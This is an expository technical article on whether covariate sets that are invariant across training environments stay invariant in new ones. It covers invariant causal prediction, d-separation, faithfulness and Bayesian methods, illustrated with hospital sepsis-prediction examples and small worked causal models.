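# Whether Covariate Sets That Are Invariant in Training Environments Stay Invariant in New Ones

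## What is an invariant set of covariates?

An invariant set of covariates is a group of measured inputs whose relationship with an outcome stays the same across several settings, such as hospitals, laboratories or years. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers look for such sets because a model fitted in one setting often predicts badly in another, and a relationship that holds in every setting with data seems more likely to hold in settings without data. Whether it does depends on how the new setting differs from the old ones.

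Hospitals have run into this with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US maker of hospital record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran it in the background at four US health systems and measured the area under its ROC curve, the chance that the model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5. The model scored 0.84 at one system and 0.65 at another. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a review for clinicians, cites 0.63 at a large academic centre, where the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

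One possible reason, according to Wong and colleagues, is that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, but how early and how readily they do so varies between hospitals, so a prescription can be much stronger evidence of sepsis in one hospital than in another. This is only a suspicion, and differences in the mix of patients also affect the score. Epic's revised model of 2022 did better, scoring 0.82 to 0.92 across the same four systems, but each site had first re-tuned it on its own past patients. Re-tuning requires data from the hospital where the model will be used, so a hospital that has supplied none is a harder case.

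### Environments and invariance

An *environment* is a setting whose data all come from one probability distribution. Here each hospital is an environment, but an environment could also be a laboratory condition or a period of time. The *covariates* X1, X2, … are the measured inputs, and the *response* Y is the quantity to predict. *Domain generalisation* means predicting Y in an environment that contributed no training data. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2018) defines the task as using samples from D training environments to find a function of the covariates with a small expected squared error in environment D + 1. The paper adds that no method can beat simple baselines unless something restricts how the environments differ.

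Invariance is one such restriction. Take a subset S of the covariates and write X_S for their values. S is *invariant* over a collection of environments if, for any two environments e and f in the collection,

P_e(Y | X_S = x) = P_f(Y | X_S = x)

for every value x that can occur in both. In hospital terms: pick out the patients with a given age and a given blood pressure in each hospital, and the spread of outcomes among them is the same everywhere, even if one hospital has many more such patients than another. Invariance always refers to some collection of environments, so a set can be *invariant in training* without being *invariant in the new environment*.

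*Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* (Pfister, Williams et al., 2021) uses a weaker condition, requiring only the mean of Y given X_S to be the same across environments. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which learns a representation instead of selecting a subset, also uses a condition on the mean. If two hospitals have the same average outcome at each value of X_S, but outcomes scatter twice as widely around it in one hospital, the mean is invariant and the distribution is not.

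Work in this area usually assumes *covariate shift*, meaning that the distribution of Y given *all* the covariates is the same everywhere and only the distribution of the covariates changes. This is invariance with S equal to the full set. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues relax it by requiring only that some subset be invariant. For the sepsis model, covariate shift would mean that two patients who match on every measurement, including prescriptions, have the same risk in every hospital. Invariance given a subset lets the modeller drop the prescription and keep the rest. Invariance of the full set doesn't imply invariance of a given smaller set, or the reverse, because adding or removing a covariate can destroy invariance.

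### Why the direct causes form an invariant set

Working out which subsets are likely to be invariant requires a description of how the data arise. A *structural causal model* provides one equation per variable, giving it as a function of its direct causes and its own noise term, with all the noise terms independent of one another. A variable's equation is its *mechanism*. The causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect and, in the standard case, no cycles. A variable's direct causes are its *parents*, its direct effects are its *children*, and all the variables it affects, directly or indirectly, are its *descendants*.

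An *intervention* changes one or more mechanisms and leaves the others unchanged. It can be drastic, such as fixing a drug dose by protocol, or mild, such as admitting somewhat older patients. The environments are then versions of one model under different interventions, which need not be planned.

Changing a covariate does not always change the response. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) gives the example of an insurer who predicts claims from a car's safety features and colour, both of which correlate with claims. A customer who installs safety features lowers both the predicted and the real risk, while one who picks a different colour may lower only the predicted risk.

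The environment can be added to the graph as a node E, with no parents and an arrow to each variable whose mechanism differs between environments. If E is treated as a random variable, S is invariant exactly when Y is independent of E given X_S, meaning that once the covariates in S are known, knowing the hospital does not improve the prediction of Y. Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, proves this equivalence for a version of the criterion that assumes no particular form for the relationship between Y and the covariates, provided the same covariate values can occur in every environment.

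If E has no arrow into Y, any mechanism except Y's may change. The parents of Y then form an invariant set.

1. The mechanism of Y has the form Y := f(parents of Y, N), where N is the noise term belonging to Y.
2. The graph has no cycles, so Y has no influence on its own parents. Their values come from other noise terms, and N is independent of them.
3. Hold the parents at some value x. Y is then f(x, N), and its distribution depends on f, on x and on the distribution of N.
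4. Now alter other mechanisms in any way that creates no cycle and leaves the noise terms independent. The value x may become more common or rarer, but f and the distribution of N are as before, and N is still independent of the parents. The distribution of Y given x has not moved.

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) prove the result for linear models in *Causal inference using invariant prediction* and extend it to nonlinear ones. An intervention on Y breaks step 4. A hidden confounder, an unmeasured variable that affects both a covariate and Y, can break step 2. S must also contain every parent of Y, because the variation of a missing parent ends up in the noise, which then changes whenever an environment changes that parent.

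The idea is much older than its use in machine learning. In 1944, the economist Trygve Haavelmo wrote of the *autonomy* of an equation that stays the same when others in its system change. Researchers who study causal graphs call a similar property *modularity*.

### A running model

A small model with two covariates makes all this concrete:

- X1 := m + N1
- Y := X1 + NY
- X2 := Y + d + N2

The three noise terms are independent and standard normal. Y has one parent, X1, and one child, X2. For example, X1 could be the severity of an infection, Y the harm it does, and X2 the amount of antibiotic the doctors give. Then m is how sick a hospital's patients tend to be, and d is how freely its doctors prescribe. There are two training environments, one with m = 0 and one with m = 2. Both have d = 0, so E has an arrow only into X1.

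The two covariates have four subsets. With no covariates, the best prediction is the mean of Y, which is m. Since m is 0 in one environment and 2 in the other, the empty set is not invariant in training.

Given X1, the response is X1 plus standard normal noise for every value of m, so the set {X1} is invariant in training. The best prediction from X1 is X1, with a mean squared error of 1.

Before X2 is observed, Y is normal with mean m and variance 2, since it carries the noise of X1 as well as its own. X2 is Y plus an error of variance 1. The mean of Y given X2 alone is an average of m and X2, weighted by the inverses of these variances, 1/2 and 1. Rescaled to sum to one, the weights are 1/3 and 2/3, so the mean is m/3 + 2·X2/3. When X2 = 3, the mean of Y is 2 in the first environment and about 2.67 in the second, so {X2} is not invariant in training.

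Given X1 alone, Y has mean X1 and variance 1. X2 is a separate measurement of Y with the same variance, so the two covariates get equal weight. Given both, the mean of Y is (X1 + X2)/2 and the expected squared error falls to 0.5. Neither depends on m, because m affects Y only through X1. So {X1, X2} is also invariant in training.

| Covariates used | Mean of Y when m = 0 | Mean of Y when m = 2 | Squared error | Invariant in training? |
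|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 2 | No |
| X1 | X1 | X1 | 1 | Yes |
| X2 | 2·X2/3 | 2/3 + 2·X2/3 | 0.67 | No |
| X1 and X2 | (X1 + X2)/2 | (X1 + X2)/2 | 0.5 | Yes |

The table gives the error of the best predictor fitted within each environment. A single regression on X2 alone, fitted to equal amounts of data from both environments, has a squared error of 0.75. It predicts better in training than the regression on X1, even though the relationship it describes holds in neither environment. The full set of covariates is invariant, which means that the training environments satisfy ordinary covariate shift.

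Two of the four sets pass, and only one of them is the set of parents. Patel shows that this ambiguity is normal. Any set that contains all the parents of Y and no descendants of Y is invariant, because Y is independent of its other non-descendants given its parents. A set that includes a descendant of Y can be ruled out only if some environment alters a mechanism on the path from Y to that descendant. Neither training environment does so here. If one of them had used a different d, the mean of Y given both covariates would have been (X1 + X2 − d)/2, and {X1, X2} would have failed.

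Which sets are invariant therefore depends on what the environments change. Pfister and colleagues use a toy model with the same three equations, but their environments shift X2 and leave X1 alone. In their version, the empty set is invariant along with {X1}, because nothing that affects Y changes between environments, while {X1, X2} is not.

### Invariant causal prediction

So far the causal graph was given. In practice an analyst usually has only the data and the environment labels, and Peters and colleagues proposed a way to work backwards from those. If the parents of Y are always invariant, a set that turns out not to be invariant cannot be the set of parents. Their method, *invariant causal prediction*, has three steps:

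1. For every subset S of the covariates, test the hypothesis that S is invariant in training, at some significance level α such as 5 per cent.
2. Keep every subset that the test does not reject.
3. Report the intersection of the kept subsets, that is, the covariates that appear in all of them.

In the faster of the two forms of the test that Peters and colleagues describe, the analyst fits one linear regression of Y on X_S to the pooled data from all environments, then compares the residuals (the gaps between actual and predicted values) across environments. If their means or variances differ by more than chance would explain, the analyst rejects S as invariant. Both comparisons are necessary. In a worked example in the paper, one covariate has nearly the same regression slope in two environments, and only the difference in residual variance shows that it is not invariant.

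With plenty of data from the running model, the method rejects the empty set because its residuals average −1 in the first environment and +1 in the second. It also rejects {X2}, whose residuals average −1/4 and +1/4, a smaller but still detectable gap. It keeps {X1} and {X1, X2}, and their intersection is {X1}, which is correct because X1 is the only true parent.

With little data, the method may not identify any causes. A hundred observations from each environment give a t-statistic of about 4.3 for the gap in the residuals of {X2}, which is enough to reject {X2}. Ten observations from each give about 1.3, so the test usually won't reject {X2}. The intersection of {X1} and {X2} is empty, so the method then reports no causes, which is uninformative but not wrong.

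This caution comes with a guarantee. If the test wrongly rejects a truly invariant set with probability at most α, then

P(reported set ⊆ parents of Y) ≥ 1 − α.

The guarantee holds because the test keeps the set of parents, which is invariant, with probability at least 1 − α. Whenever it does, the intersection of the kept sets contains only parents. Any other sets the test keeps by mistake can only shrink the intersection, so the analyst needs no correction for testing many subsets. The guarantee requires the mechanism of Y to be the same in every training environment, but it does not require *faithfulness*, the assumption, common in causal discovery, that every conditional independence in the data comes from the causal graph rather than from numerical coincidence.

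The number of subsets is a practical obstacle, since twenty covariates have about a million. Peters and colleagues suggest first screening the covariates down to a short list that contains the parents with probability at least 1 − α, which lowers the guarantee to 1 − 2α.

They also checked the guarantee on simulated data, with 100 randomly chosen linear settings and 1,000 data sets from each. In every setting, the method named a false cause in at most about 5 per cent of the data sets, as it should. Each of the methods they compared it with had a rate of 40 per cent or more in some settings. But the method had less power than a rival called LiNGAM, which recovered the exact set of parents most often in 54 of the 100 settings, against 23 for invariant causal prediction. The simulated data also met the assumptions of the test, which real data may not. Patel, working with flexible nonlinear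 regressions, found that two natural ways of building the test rejected truly invariant sets 49 and 100 per cent of the time when the nominal rate was 5 per cent, so the guarantee does not hold with either.

The reported set is often small even when the test is sound. With a single environment, every set is invariant, so their intersection is empty and the method reports no covariates. With unlimited data, adding environments can enlarge the reported set but never shrink it. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data*, note that the intersection is often empty in practice, and they replace it with a probability for each candidate set.

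A more basic objection to using the intersection for prediction is that it is meant to identify the causes of Y, which need not give the most accurate forecasts. In the running model, the reported set {X1} has twice the squared error of {X1, X2}, which also passed. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues point out that when all environments are identical, invariant causal prediction uses no covariates, although the best predictor uses all of them. They therefore search the subsets in much the same way but keep the accepted set with the lowest error on held-out training data. The *stable blanket* of Pfister and colleagues is based on similar reasoning and keeps the effects of Y that are not intervened on in any environment. In the running model, both approaches choose {X1, X2}, and the training data provide no evidence against that choice because d was 0 in both environments.

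## Why can training data not show that an invariance will last?

A set of covariates that passes an invariance test has passed it for the hospitals that supplied data, and the modeller wants to use it in one that did not. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues treat that step as an assumption of its own. They take D training environments and one test environment T, and make two assumptions about some subset S* of the covariates:

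- (A1): the distribution of Y given X_S* is the same in all D training environments.
- (A1'): it is also the same in T.

An analyst can test (A1) by comparing the training environments. Testing (A1') requires values of Y from T, which the analyst does not have during training in domain generalisation.

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues call (A1') a strong assumption, and they believe that nobody can say anything nontrivial about domain generalisation without one of this type. Their theorem that a predictor built on S* has the smallest worst-case error covers only test environments that satisfy (A1'). A modeller who instead pools all the data, regresses Y on every covariate and expects the result to hold in T is still relying on covariate shift, which is (A1') for the full set of covariates.

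In *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018), Bühlmann distinguishes the observed environments, which might be ten countries, from a much larger collection that contains them, such as every country in the world. He points out that the test for invariance covers only the observed environments. Showing that invariance holds in the larger collection requires a further argument, and *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) calls the assumptions and theorems that would supply it the "missing piece" of IRM.

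### Two worlds with the same training data

A second small model shows why the argument has to come from somewhere other than the training data. Call the running model world A. World B has the same three variables and different causes:

- X1 := m + N1
- X2 := X1 + d + M2, where M2 has variance 2
- Y := (X1 + X2)/2 + MY, where MY has variance 0.5

The noise terms are again independent and normal with mean zero. In the hospital example, doctors in world A prescribe antibiotics (X2) in response to the harm they see (Y), so X2 is an effect of Y. In world B, they prescribe according to the severity of the infection, and the drug does some of the harm, so X2 is a cause of Y.

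With d = 0, as in both training environments, the two worlds produce identically distributed data. X1 is normal with mean m and variance 1 in both. In world A, substituting the equation for Y into the one for X2 gives X2 = X1 + NY + N2, so X2 given X1 has mean X1 and variance 2, as in world B. Given both covariates, Y in world A has mean (X1 + X2)/2 and variance 0.5, which matches world B's equation for Y. These three distributions determine the joint distribution of all the variables, and they agree for every m. More patients, or more hospitals with d = 0 and different values of m, would therefore not help distinguish the worlds.

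Now a new hospital opens where doctors prescribe more freely, with d = 2.

| Predictor learned in training | Squared error in training | New hospital, world A | New hospital, world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (X1 + X2)/2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

In world A the extra prescriptions have no effect on Y, so the prediction from X1 is as good as before. The prediction from both covariates is too high by 1 on average, which adds 1 to its squared error. In world B the extra antibiotics raise Y by 1. The prediction from both covariates includes this increase, while the prediction from X1 alone is too low by 1. For a general d, the squared error of the predictor that fails in each world rises by d²/4, which grows without limit as d increases.

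The rule of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, which takes the accepted set with the lowest error, picks {X1, X2} in both worlds and is wrong in world A. Invariant causal prediction returns {X1} in both worlds, and its guarantee holds because X1 is a parent of Y in each. But in world B it leaves out X2, which is also a cause of Y, and a forecaster who uses only X1 has four times the error of one who uses both covariates.

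A more sophisticated predictor doesn't avoid this problem. For any pair of values x1 and x2 in the new hospital, the best prediction is (x1 + x2 − d)/2 in world A and (x1 + x2)/2 in world B. These differ by d/2, so any single prediction misses at least one of them by at least d/4, and the larger of the two expected errors is at least 0.5 + d²/16. That is 0.75 for d = 2 and 6.75 for d = 10, even for a modeller who knows d. Methods based on partial identification aim for the best such compromise when the data narrow the truth to a range of models but not to a single one.

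An analyst who assumes faithfulness can reject world B, because one of its independences holds only by coincidence. In world A, X1 affects X2 only through Y, so X1 and X2 are independent given Y. World B has arrows between every pair of variables, and the same independence holds only because the coefficients happen to cancel. A small change to both worlds removes the coincidence. Let X1 have its own effect on X2 in world A, so that X2 := Y + X1/2 + d + N2, and in world B let X2 := 3·X1/2 + d + M2 and Y := X1/4 + X2/2 + MY. The two worlds again agree in training, both now satisfy faithfulness, and the errors at d = 2 are the same as in the table.

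Information from outside the training data can show which world is the true one. If hospital staff recorded the harm before they prescribed the drug, world B is impossible. Labelled patients from the new hospital also help, and Rojas-Carulla and colleagues note that (A1') becomes testable once they are available. Ten would usually be enough here, because in world A the predictions from both covariates are too high by 1 on average, with a standard error of about 0.22. Unlabelled patients would not help, because X1 and X2 have the same joint distribution in the new hospital in both worlds. Kühne and colleagues get invariance after deployment by assuming that they know which covariates an intervention can target and that it cannot target Y.

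A training hospital with a different d would also distinguish these two worlds, because {X1, X2} would then fail the test in world A and {X1} would fail it in world B. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues showed the effect of differences between training environments when they ran their subset search 100 times on simulated data in which some covariates were not causes of Y. With identical training environments, the search systematically selected every covariate. When the environments differed through interventions on one, two or three of the non-causes, it dropped those in a large share of the runs and usually kept the rest. They conclude that their method can exclude only covariates whose distribution shifts in training. In the running model, the distribution of X2 does shift with m, but the search still keeps X2 because its mechanism stays the same.

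Similarly, *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2021) observes that algorithms designed to make representations look alike in every domain usually succeed across the training domains, but not when test domains are included. This kind of invariance concerns the distribution of the representations, not of Y given the covariates. Matching representations in the new domain would not be enough, because the representations of one class in the old domain could coincide with those of another class in the new one.

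### Errors that more data would correct

Unlimited training data would not resolve the ambiguity between worlds A and B. With a small sample, the test may also accept a set that is not invariant even in training.

Suppose that in world A the second training hospital has d = 0.2 instead of 0. Then {X1, X2} is not invariant in training, but after a pooled regression on both covariates, the average residuals of the two hospitals differ by only about 0.05. With 100 patients from each hospital, the t-statistic is about 0.5, and the test will almost always accept the set. With 1,600 from each it is about 2, on the edge of rejection, and with 10,000 it is about 5. Patel states the general requirement as a margin: the conditional distributions for every non-invariant set must differ across environments by more than the error in estimating them. That error depends on the smallest environment and shrinks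 at best like one over the square root of that environment's sample size.

When the test has low power, invariant causal prediction keeps its guarantee but reports fewer covariates, whereas a rule that picks the most accurate accepted set may pick one that the test wrongly accepted. Large sets are particularly risky for this rule. According to *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), a survey, most tests lose power sharply as the number of conditioning covariates grows. A test based on partial correlation, for example, has n − k − 3 degrees of freedom with n observations and k conditioning covariates. Large sets also tend to have the lowest prediction error, so the rule favours the sets for which the test has the least power.

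A more fundamental limit applies when the covariates are continuous. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) considers tests of whether two variables are independent given a third. It proves that if a test wrongly rejects independence with probability at most α for every continuous distribution in which independence holds, it also rejects with probability at most α for every distribution in which independence fails. At α = 0.05, such a test is no better at detecting dependence than ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5 per cent of the time. The result covers invariance tests, because one of the variables can be the environment label.

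The proof hides information in digits too small to be measured. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin et al., 2025) illustrates this with two variables that both depend on the thirtieth decimal place of a third. In the hospital case, suppose this digit of a patient's severity tends to differ between hospitals and also affects the harm. Patients with the same measured severity then do worse in one hospital than in the other, so {X1} looks non-invariant. Given the exact severity, though, the hospital makes no difference, so {X1} is invariant. A test that must never wrongly reject {X1} in such a case can't reject ordinary non-invariant sets either, because the data look the same.

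If the covariates take only a few values, the analyst can avoid the problem by comparing the hospitals separately at each value. Otherwise, a useful test has to assume something about the distributions. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) lists the common assumptions, which include a known parametric model, a known conditional distribution and smoothness. Peters and colleagues use tests that assume linearity, and more data won't fix the errors that a wrong assumption causes. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models* (2017) gives an example in which a linear method applied to nonlinear data selects a wrong set that includes a descendant of Y.

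Shah and Peters propose a test that relies on regression instead. To test invariance across two environments, the analyst would regress Y on the covariates, regress the environment label on the same covariates, and check whether the two sets of residuals are correlated. Under mild further conditions, the test is valid if the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the sample size. It can miss a difference between hospitals that affects only the spread of Y. He and colleagues studied a broader family of tests based on kernels (functions that measure how similar two data points are). They trace false rejections to errors in the regression step, and found that choosing a kernel to increase power tends to make false rejections more common.

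All of these difficulties concern (A1). Even an analyst who knew exactly which sets are invariant in training would have the same two candidates, {X1} and {X1, X2}, in worlds A and B.

### Probabilities for candidate sets

Two groups in 2025 replaced the accept-or-reject test with Bayesian probabilities. Wu and colleagues treat the invariant set as an unknown with a prior probability P(S) for each candidate S. For each S they fit one model of Y given X_S to the pooled data, written g, and a separate model p_e in each environment e. The probability of S after seeing the data is then

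P(S | data) ∝ P(S) × ∏ g(y | x_S) / p_e(y | x_S),

where the product runs over all patients in all environments. If S is invariant, the pooled and separate models agree and every ratio is 1. If it is not, the pooled model fits worse and the product falls towards zero as data accumulate.

In the running model, with linear regressions and equal prior probabilities for the four subsets, ten patients from each hospital typically give {X1} and {X1, X2} posterior probabilities of about 43 per cent each, {X2} about 13 per cent and the empty set about 1 per cent. (These figures ignore the noise in the fitted models.) With 100 patients from each hospital, the probability of {X2} falls below one in 100,000 and {X1} and {X1, X2} have about 50 per cent each. The probabilities therefore reflect the uncertainty from a small sample and show that two candidates remain. Wu and colleagues say that the posterior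 spreads over several sets when several are invariant, which is more likely with few environments. In one of their simulated examples, the posterior had several peaks with two environments and one peak after they added a third.

The 50 per cent comes from the prior, because both sets are known to be invariant in training. It is not the chance that {X1} will be invariant in the new hospital. A prior that made {X1} twice as probable as {X1, X2} would give 67 and 33 per cent, and more patients from the same two hospitals would not systematically move the split either way. Worlds A and B give the same probabilities because they give the same data. A probability near 1 does not establish (A1) either. Wu and colleagues show that when no set is exactly invariant, the posterior concentrates on the one that comes closest.

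*Bayesian Hierarchical Invariant Prediction* (Madaleno, Sand and colleagues, 2025) avoids the search over subsets by fitting one regression on all the covariates. Each environment has its own coefficients, drawn from a common distribution. With enough data, a covariate's *pooling factor* tends to 1 if its coefficient is the same in every environment, and to 0 otherwise. The method selects covariates with a high pooling factor and an effect clearly different from zero. In the running model, both coefficients are 1/2 in both training hospitals, so with enough data the method should select X1 and X2, which is right in world B but wrong in world A.

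Both methods define invariance over a specified collection of environments, which for Madaleno and colleagues are the ones in the data. The main theorem of Wu and colleagues also covers new hospitals from a fixed collection, but only by assuming that the training environments are a random sample from that collection and that their number grows without limit. Suppose instead that the data come from only two hospitals, picked at random from a large collection in which one in ten has d = 2 and the rest have d = 0. There is about an 81 per cent chance that both have d = 0, in which case the posterior is the same as it would be if every hospital had d = 0.

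## Which assumptions make the invariance carry over to a new environment?

The analyst cannot use training data to tell world A from world B, so they have to add an assumption about how the new hospital may differ from the old ones. The proposals in the literature differ in which changes they allow at the new hospital and in how much the analyst must know beforehand.

### Assuming (A1') outright

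(A1') does not require a causal graph, a list of interventions or faithfulness. It allows any change, including changes to hidden variables, as long as the distribution of Y given X_S* stays the same. Testing it requires labelled data from the new environment.

The assumption concerns one particular set S*, but the analyst usually doesn't know which set that is. In practice, the analyst therefore makes the stronger assumption that any set that passes in training will also pass in the new environment. Magliacane, van Ommen and colleagues (2017) point out in *Domain Adaptation by Using Causal Inference to Predict Invariant Conditional Distributions* that this can fail in simple cases. Their counterexample has the same structure as world A, where {X1, X2} passes in training and fails in the new hospital.

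The other conditions are meant to imply (A1') using claims that an expert on hospitals could judge, such as which mechanisms a hospital can change.

### A fixed causal graph

Pfister and colleagues add an *intervention variable* to the graph for each thing that environments can change. These variables are unobserved, no covariate affects them, and none has an arrow into Y. All environments share the same graph and differ only in the equations that contain an intervention variable. In the running model, m and d are the intervention variables, with arrows m → X1 and d → X2.

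The proof that invariance carries over uses *d-separation*, a rule for reading independences off a graph. A path between two variables is a sequence of arrows connecting them, regardless of the arrows' directions. A variable on the path is a *collider* if both neighbouring arrows point into it. A set S blocks the path if it contains a non-collider on the path, or if the path has a collider that is not in S and has no descendants in S. S d-separates two variables if it blocks every path between them. In a structural causal model without cycles, d-separation implies conditional independence. This is the *Markov property*. Faithfulness is the converse, that conditional independence implies d-separation.

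Colliders need their own rule because conditioning on a common effect makes its causes dependent. In the running model, d and Y both affect X2. Across all patients, how freely a hospital prescribes is unrelated to how much harm a patient has suffered. But among patients who received a lot of antibiotics, severe harm is less likely at hospitals that prescribe freely.

Suppose now that S d-separates every intervention variable from Y. Pfister and colleagues show in four steps that S is invariant everywhere:

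1. Add a variable E whose value is the environment, with the new environment among its possible values. Environments act only through the intervention variables, so E has arrows only into those.
2. Every path from E to Y goes into an intervention variable and out again towards Y. S blocks the rest of that path, so it blocks the whole path.
3. By the Markov property, Y is independent of E given X_S.
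4. The distribution of Y given X_S is therefore the same for every value of E, including the new one, and so is its mean.

A set that d-separates Y from m and d stays invariant however much they change, whether d is 2 or 200. In the running model, {X1} blocks the path m → X1 → Y because it contains X1, and it blocks d → X2 ← Y because it leaves out the collider X2. Adding X2 to the set opens the second path. An analyst who has the graph can see this without data.

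Without the graph, the analyst must infer d-separation from the training data, which requires two more assumptions. First, the training environments must be informative enough that if the mean of Y given X_S is the same in all of them, then Y is independent of every intervention variable given X_S. Second, faithfulness must hold, so that these independences imply d-separations.

The two training hospitals of the running model are informative if m is the only thing that can change between hospitals. If d can also change, they are not informative, because the conditional mean of Y given X1 and X2 is the same in both hospitals even though Y depends on d given X1 and X2. Whether the training environments are informative therefore depends on which interventions are possible as much as on the data. We cannot test this requirement with the data, because nobody observes the intervention variables.

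Formally, the graph must stay the same in the new environment, because a new arrow can open a path and break the invariance. Deleting an arrow is harmless because it cannot open a path. For example, the invariance would still hold under a strict protocol that fixes the dose regardless of the harm, which would delete the arrow Y → X2.

The condition also excludes hidden confounders. Suppose that frailty H, which nobody records, has mean 0 and variance 1 and raises both severity and harm, so that X1 := m + H + N1 and Y := X1 + H + NY. The expected frailty of a patient with a given X1 is (X1 − m)/2, which falls as m rises because a severe infection is a weaker sign of frailty in a hospital with sicker patients. Patients with X1 = 3 then have a mean harm of 4.5 when m = 0 and 3.5 when m = 2. No set of covariates is invariant here, because leaving X1 out leaves the path m → X1 → Y open, and including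 it opens m → X1 ← H → Y. Kühne and colleagues use the same graph as their example in which no set of covariates separates the environment from the response. In this example, the training data would reveal the problem, because m differs between the two hospitals.

### Why faithfulness is needed

Let X3 measure how short-staffed the hospital is when a patient arrives, and let Y := X1 + X3 + NY. In the first training hospital, X1 and X3 are both standard normal. The second hospital has sicker patients but more staff, which shifts X1 by +1 and X3 by −1. The shifts cancel, so Y is normal with mean 0 and variance 3 in both hospitals. The empty set is therefore invariant in training, and collecting more data from these hospitals would not rule it out.

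A new hospital then has sicker patients and ordinary staffing, so only X1 shifts. The mean of Y there is 1, and the squared error of the constant prediction 0 rises from 3 to 4. For a shift of s, the error would be 3 + s².

The paths E → X1 → Y and E → X3 → Y are both open when the analyst conditions on nothing, so the graph does not imply that Y is independent of E. The independence arises only because the two shifts happen to be the right sizes to cancel, a coincidence that faithfulness rules out. If each covariate has its own intervention variable, as in the scheme of Pfister and colleagues, one could also attribute the failure to uninformative environments, because X1 and X3 always shifted together in the training hospitals. A third training hospital with sicker patients and ordinary staffing would have exposed the problem.

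Choosing the most accurate accepted set would avoid the problem here, because {X1, X3} also passes and has a squared error of 1. If the hospitals had not recorded X3, only the empty set would pass.

Even if exact cancellation is unlikely, near cancellation, such as shifts of +1 and −0.9, causes the same trouble unless the samples are large enough to detect the remaining difference. Cancellation can also be deliberate. A health authority that sends more staff to hospitals with sicker patients is trying to keep outcomes equal, and the better it succeeds, the closer the training data come to violating faithfulness.

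### Independences that persist in the new domain

Magliacane and colleagues allow hidden confounders and do not need to know the graph or which variables an intervention targets. They describe environments by *context variables*. One of these, C1, is 0 in the training domains and 1 in the new ones, while others, like m in the running model, vary among the training domains. They assume that no measured property of the system affects a context variable or shares a hidden cause with one. They then make three further assumptions:

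- The joint distribution of all variables, contexts included, has the Markov property and is faithful to a causal graph.
- Any conditional independence that involves Y and holds in the training domains also holds in the new ones.
- C1 has no direct effect on Y.

The assumption about independences does not cover any statement about C1 itself. In world A, Y is independent of m given X1 and X2 among hospitals with d = 0, and also among hospitals with d = 2, where the mean of Y is (X1 + X2 − 2)/2 for every m. The independence persists, as the assumption requires, yet a predictor learned from hospitals with d = 0 is wrong by 1 in hospitals with d = 2. For the predictor to transfer, the covariate set must also d-separate C1 from Y.

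The three assumptions are sometimes enough to prove that the invariance carries over. In the running model, Y depends on m but is independent of m given X1, and X2 is independent of m given Y. Magliacane and colleagues use the same pattern as an example. Under faithfulness, this pattern implies that X1 causes Y, that Y causes X2, and that no hidden variable confounds either link. C1 cannot act on Y directly, so it can affect Y only through X1, and {X1} must d-separate C1 from Y.

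The proof works only if the pattern is present. In the modified versions of worlds A and B, where X1 has its own effect on X2 and both worlds are faithful, X2 still depends on m given Y. The assumptions then don't guarantee that either {X1} or {X1, X2} stays invariant in a new environment.

Magliacane and colleagues concede that their assumption about independences may not seem intuitive, but they show that it follows from a stronger and more natural one. The stronger assumption is that the causal structure among the other variables is the same in the training and new domains and that both distributions are faithful to it. The weaker assumption also allows extra independences in the new domain, which would arise if a protocol made the dose independent of its usual causes.

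They call the assumption of no direct effects strong, but think that the task needs some assumption of this kind. Their example is a genetics experiment that switches off one gene at a time and measures the activity of many. As far as biologists know, switching off a gene directly changes only that gene's activity, so the assumption is reasonable for predicting the activity of any other gene. The assumption also becomes weaker as the analyst measures more variables, since an effect that runs through a measured variable is not direct.

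Training data can show which independences hold in the training domains, but not whether those involving Y also hold in the new domain. Unlabelled data from the new domain sometimes show that C1 has no direct effect on Y. The search procedure of Magliacane and colleagues uses such data, but they are not available in strict domain generalisation.

### New causal arrows

So far the new environment has not been allowed to add a cause. A lemma by Kühne and colleagues relaxes this for the stable blanket, which consists of three groups of covariates:

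- the parents of Y;
- the children of Y that are neither targets of intervention nor downstream of a child that is;
- the other parents of those children.

The *forbidden* covariates are the children of Y that are targets and everything downstream of them. The new environment may replace the mechanism of any covariate that was already a target in the training graph. The new mechanism may use additional covariates as inputs, as long as they are not forbidden and the new arrows do not create a cycle. It may use Y only if the old mechanism did. Under these conditions, the stable blanket is the same in the old and new graphs and still d-separates Y from E.

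The proof first shows that no covariate becomes newly forbidden. If one did, a path from an intervened child of Y would lead to it through a new arrow. The first new arrow on that path would start at a covariate reached through old arrows only, so that covariate was already forbidden. But the limits rule out new arrows from forbidden covariates. The proof then shows that the children kept in the stable blanket have the same parents as before, because new arrows point only into targets and none of those children is a target.

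For example, we can add two covariates to the running model. The amount of fluids is X5 := v + N5, where v varies between hospitals, and a blood marker that rises with harm and falls with fluids is X4 := Y − X5 + N4. The noise terms are again standard normal. Nobody intervenes on the marker, so the stable blanket is {X1, X4, X5}. The best prediction from it is (X1 + X4 + X5)/2, with a mean squared error of 0.5. Suppose doctors in a new hospital start consulting the marker before prescribing antibiotics. This adds the arrow X4 → X2, which the lemma allows, and the prediction is as good as before.

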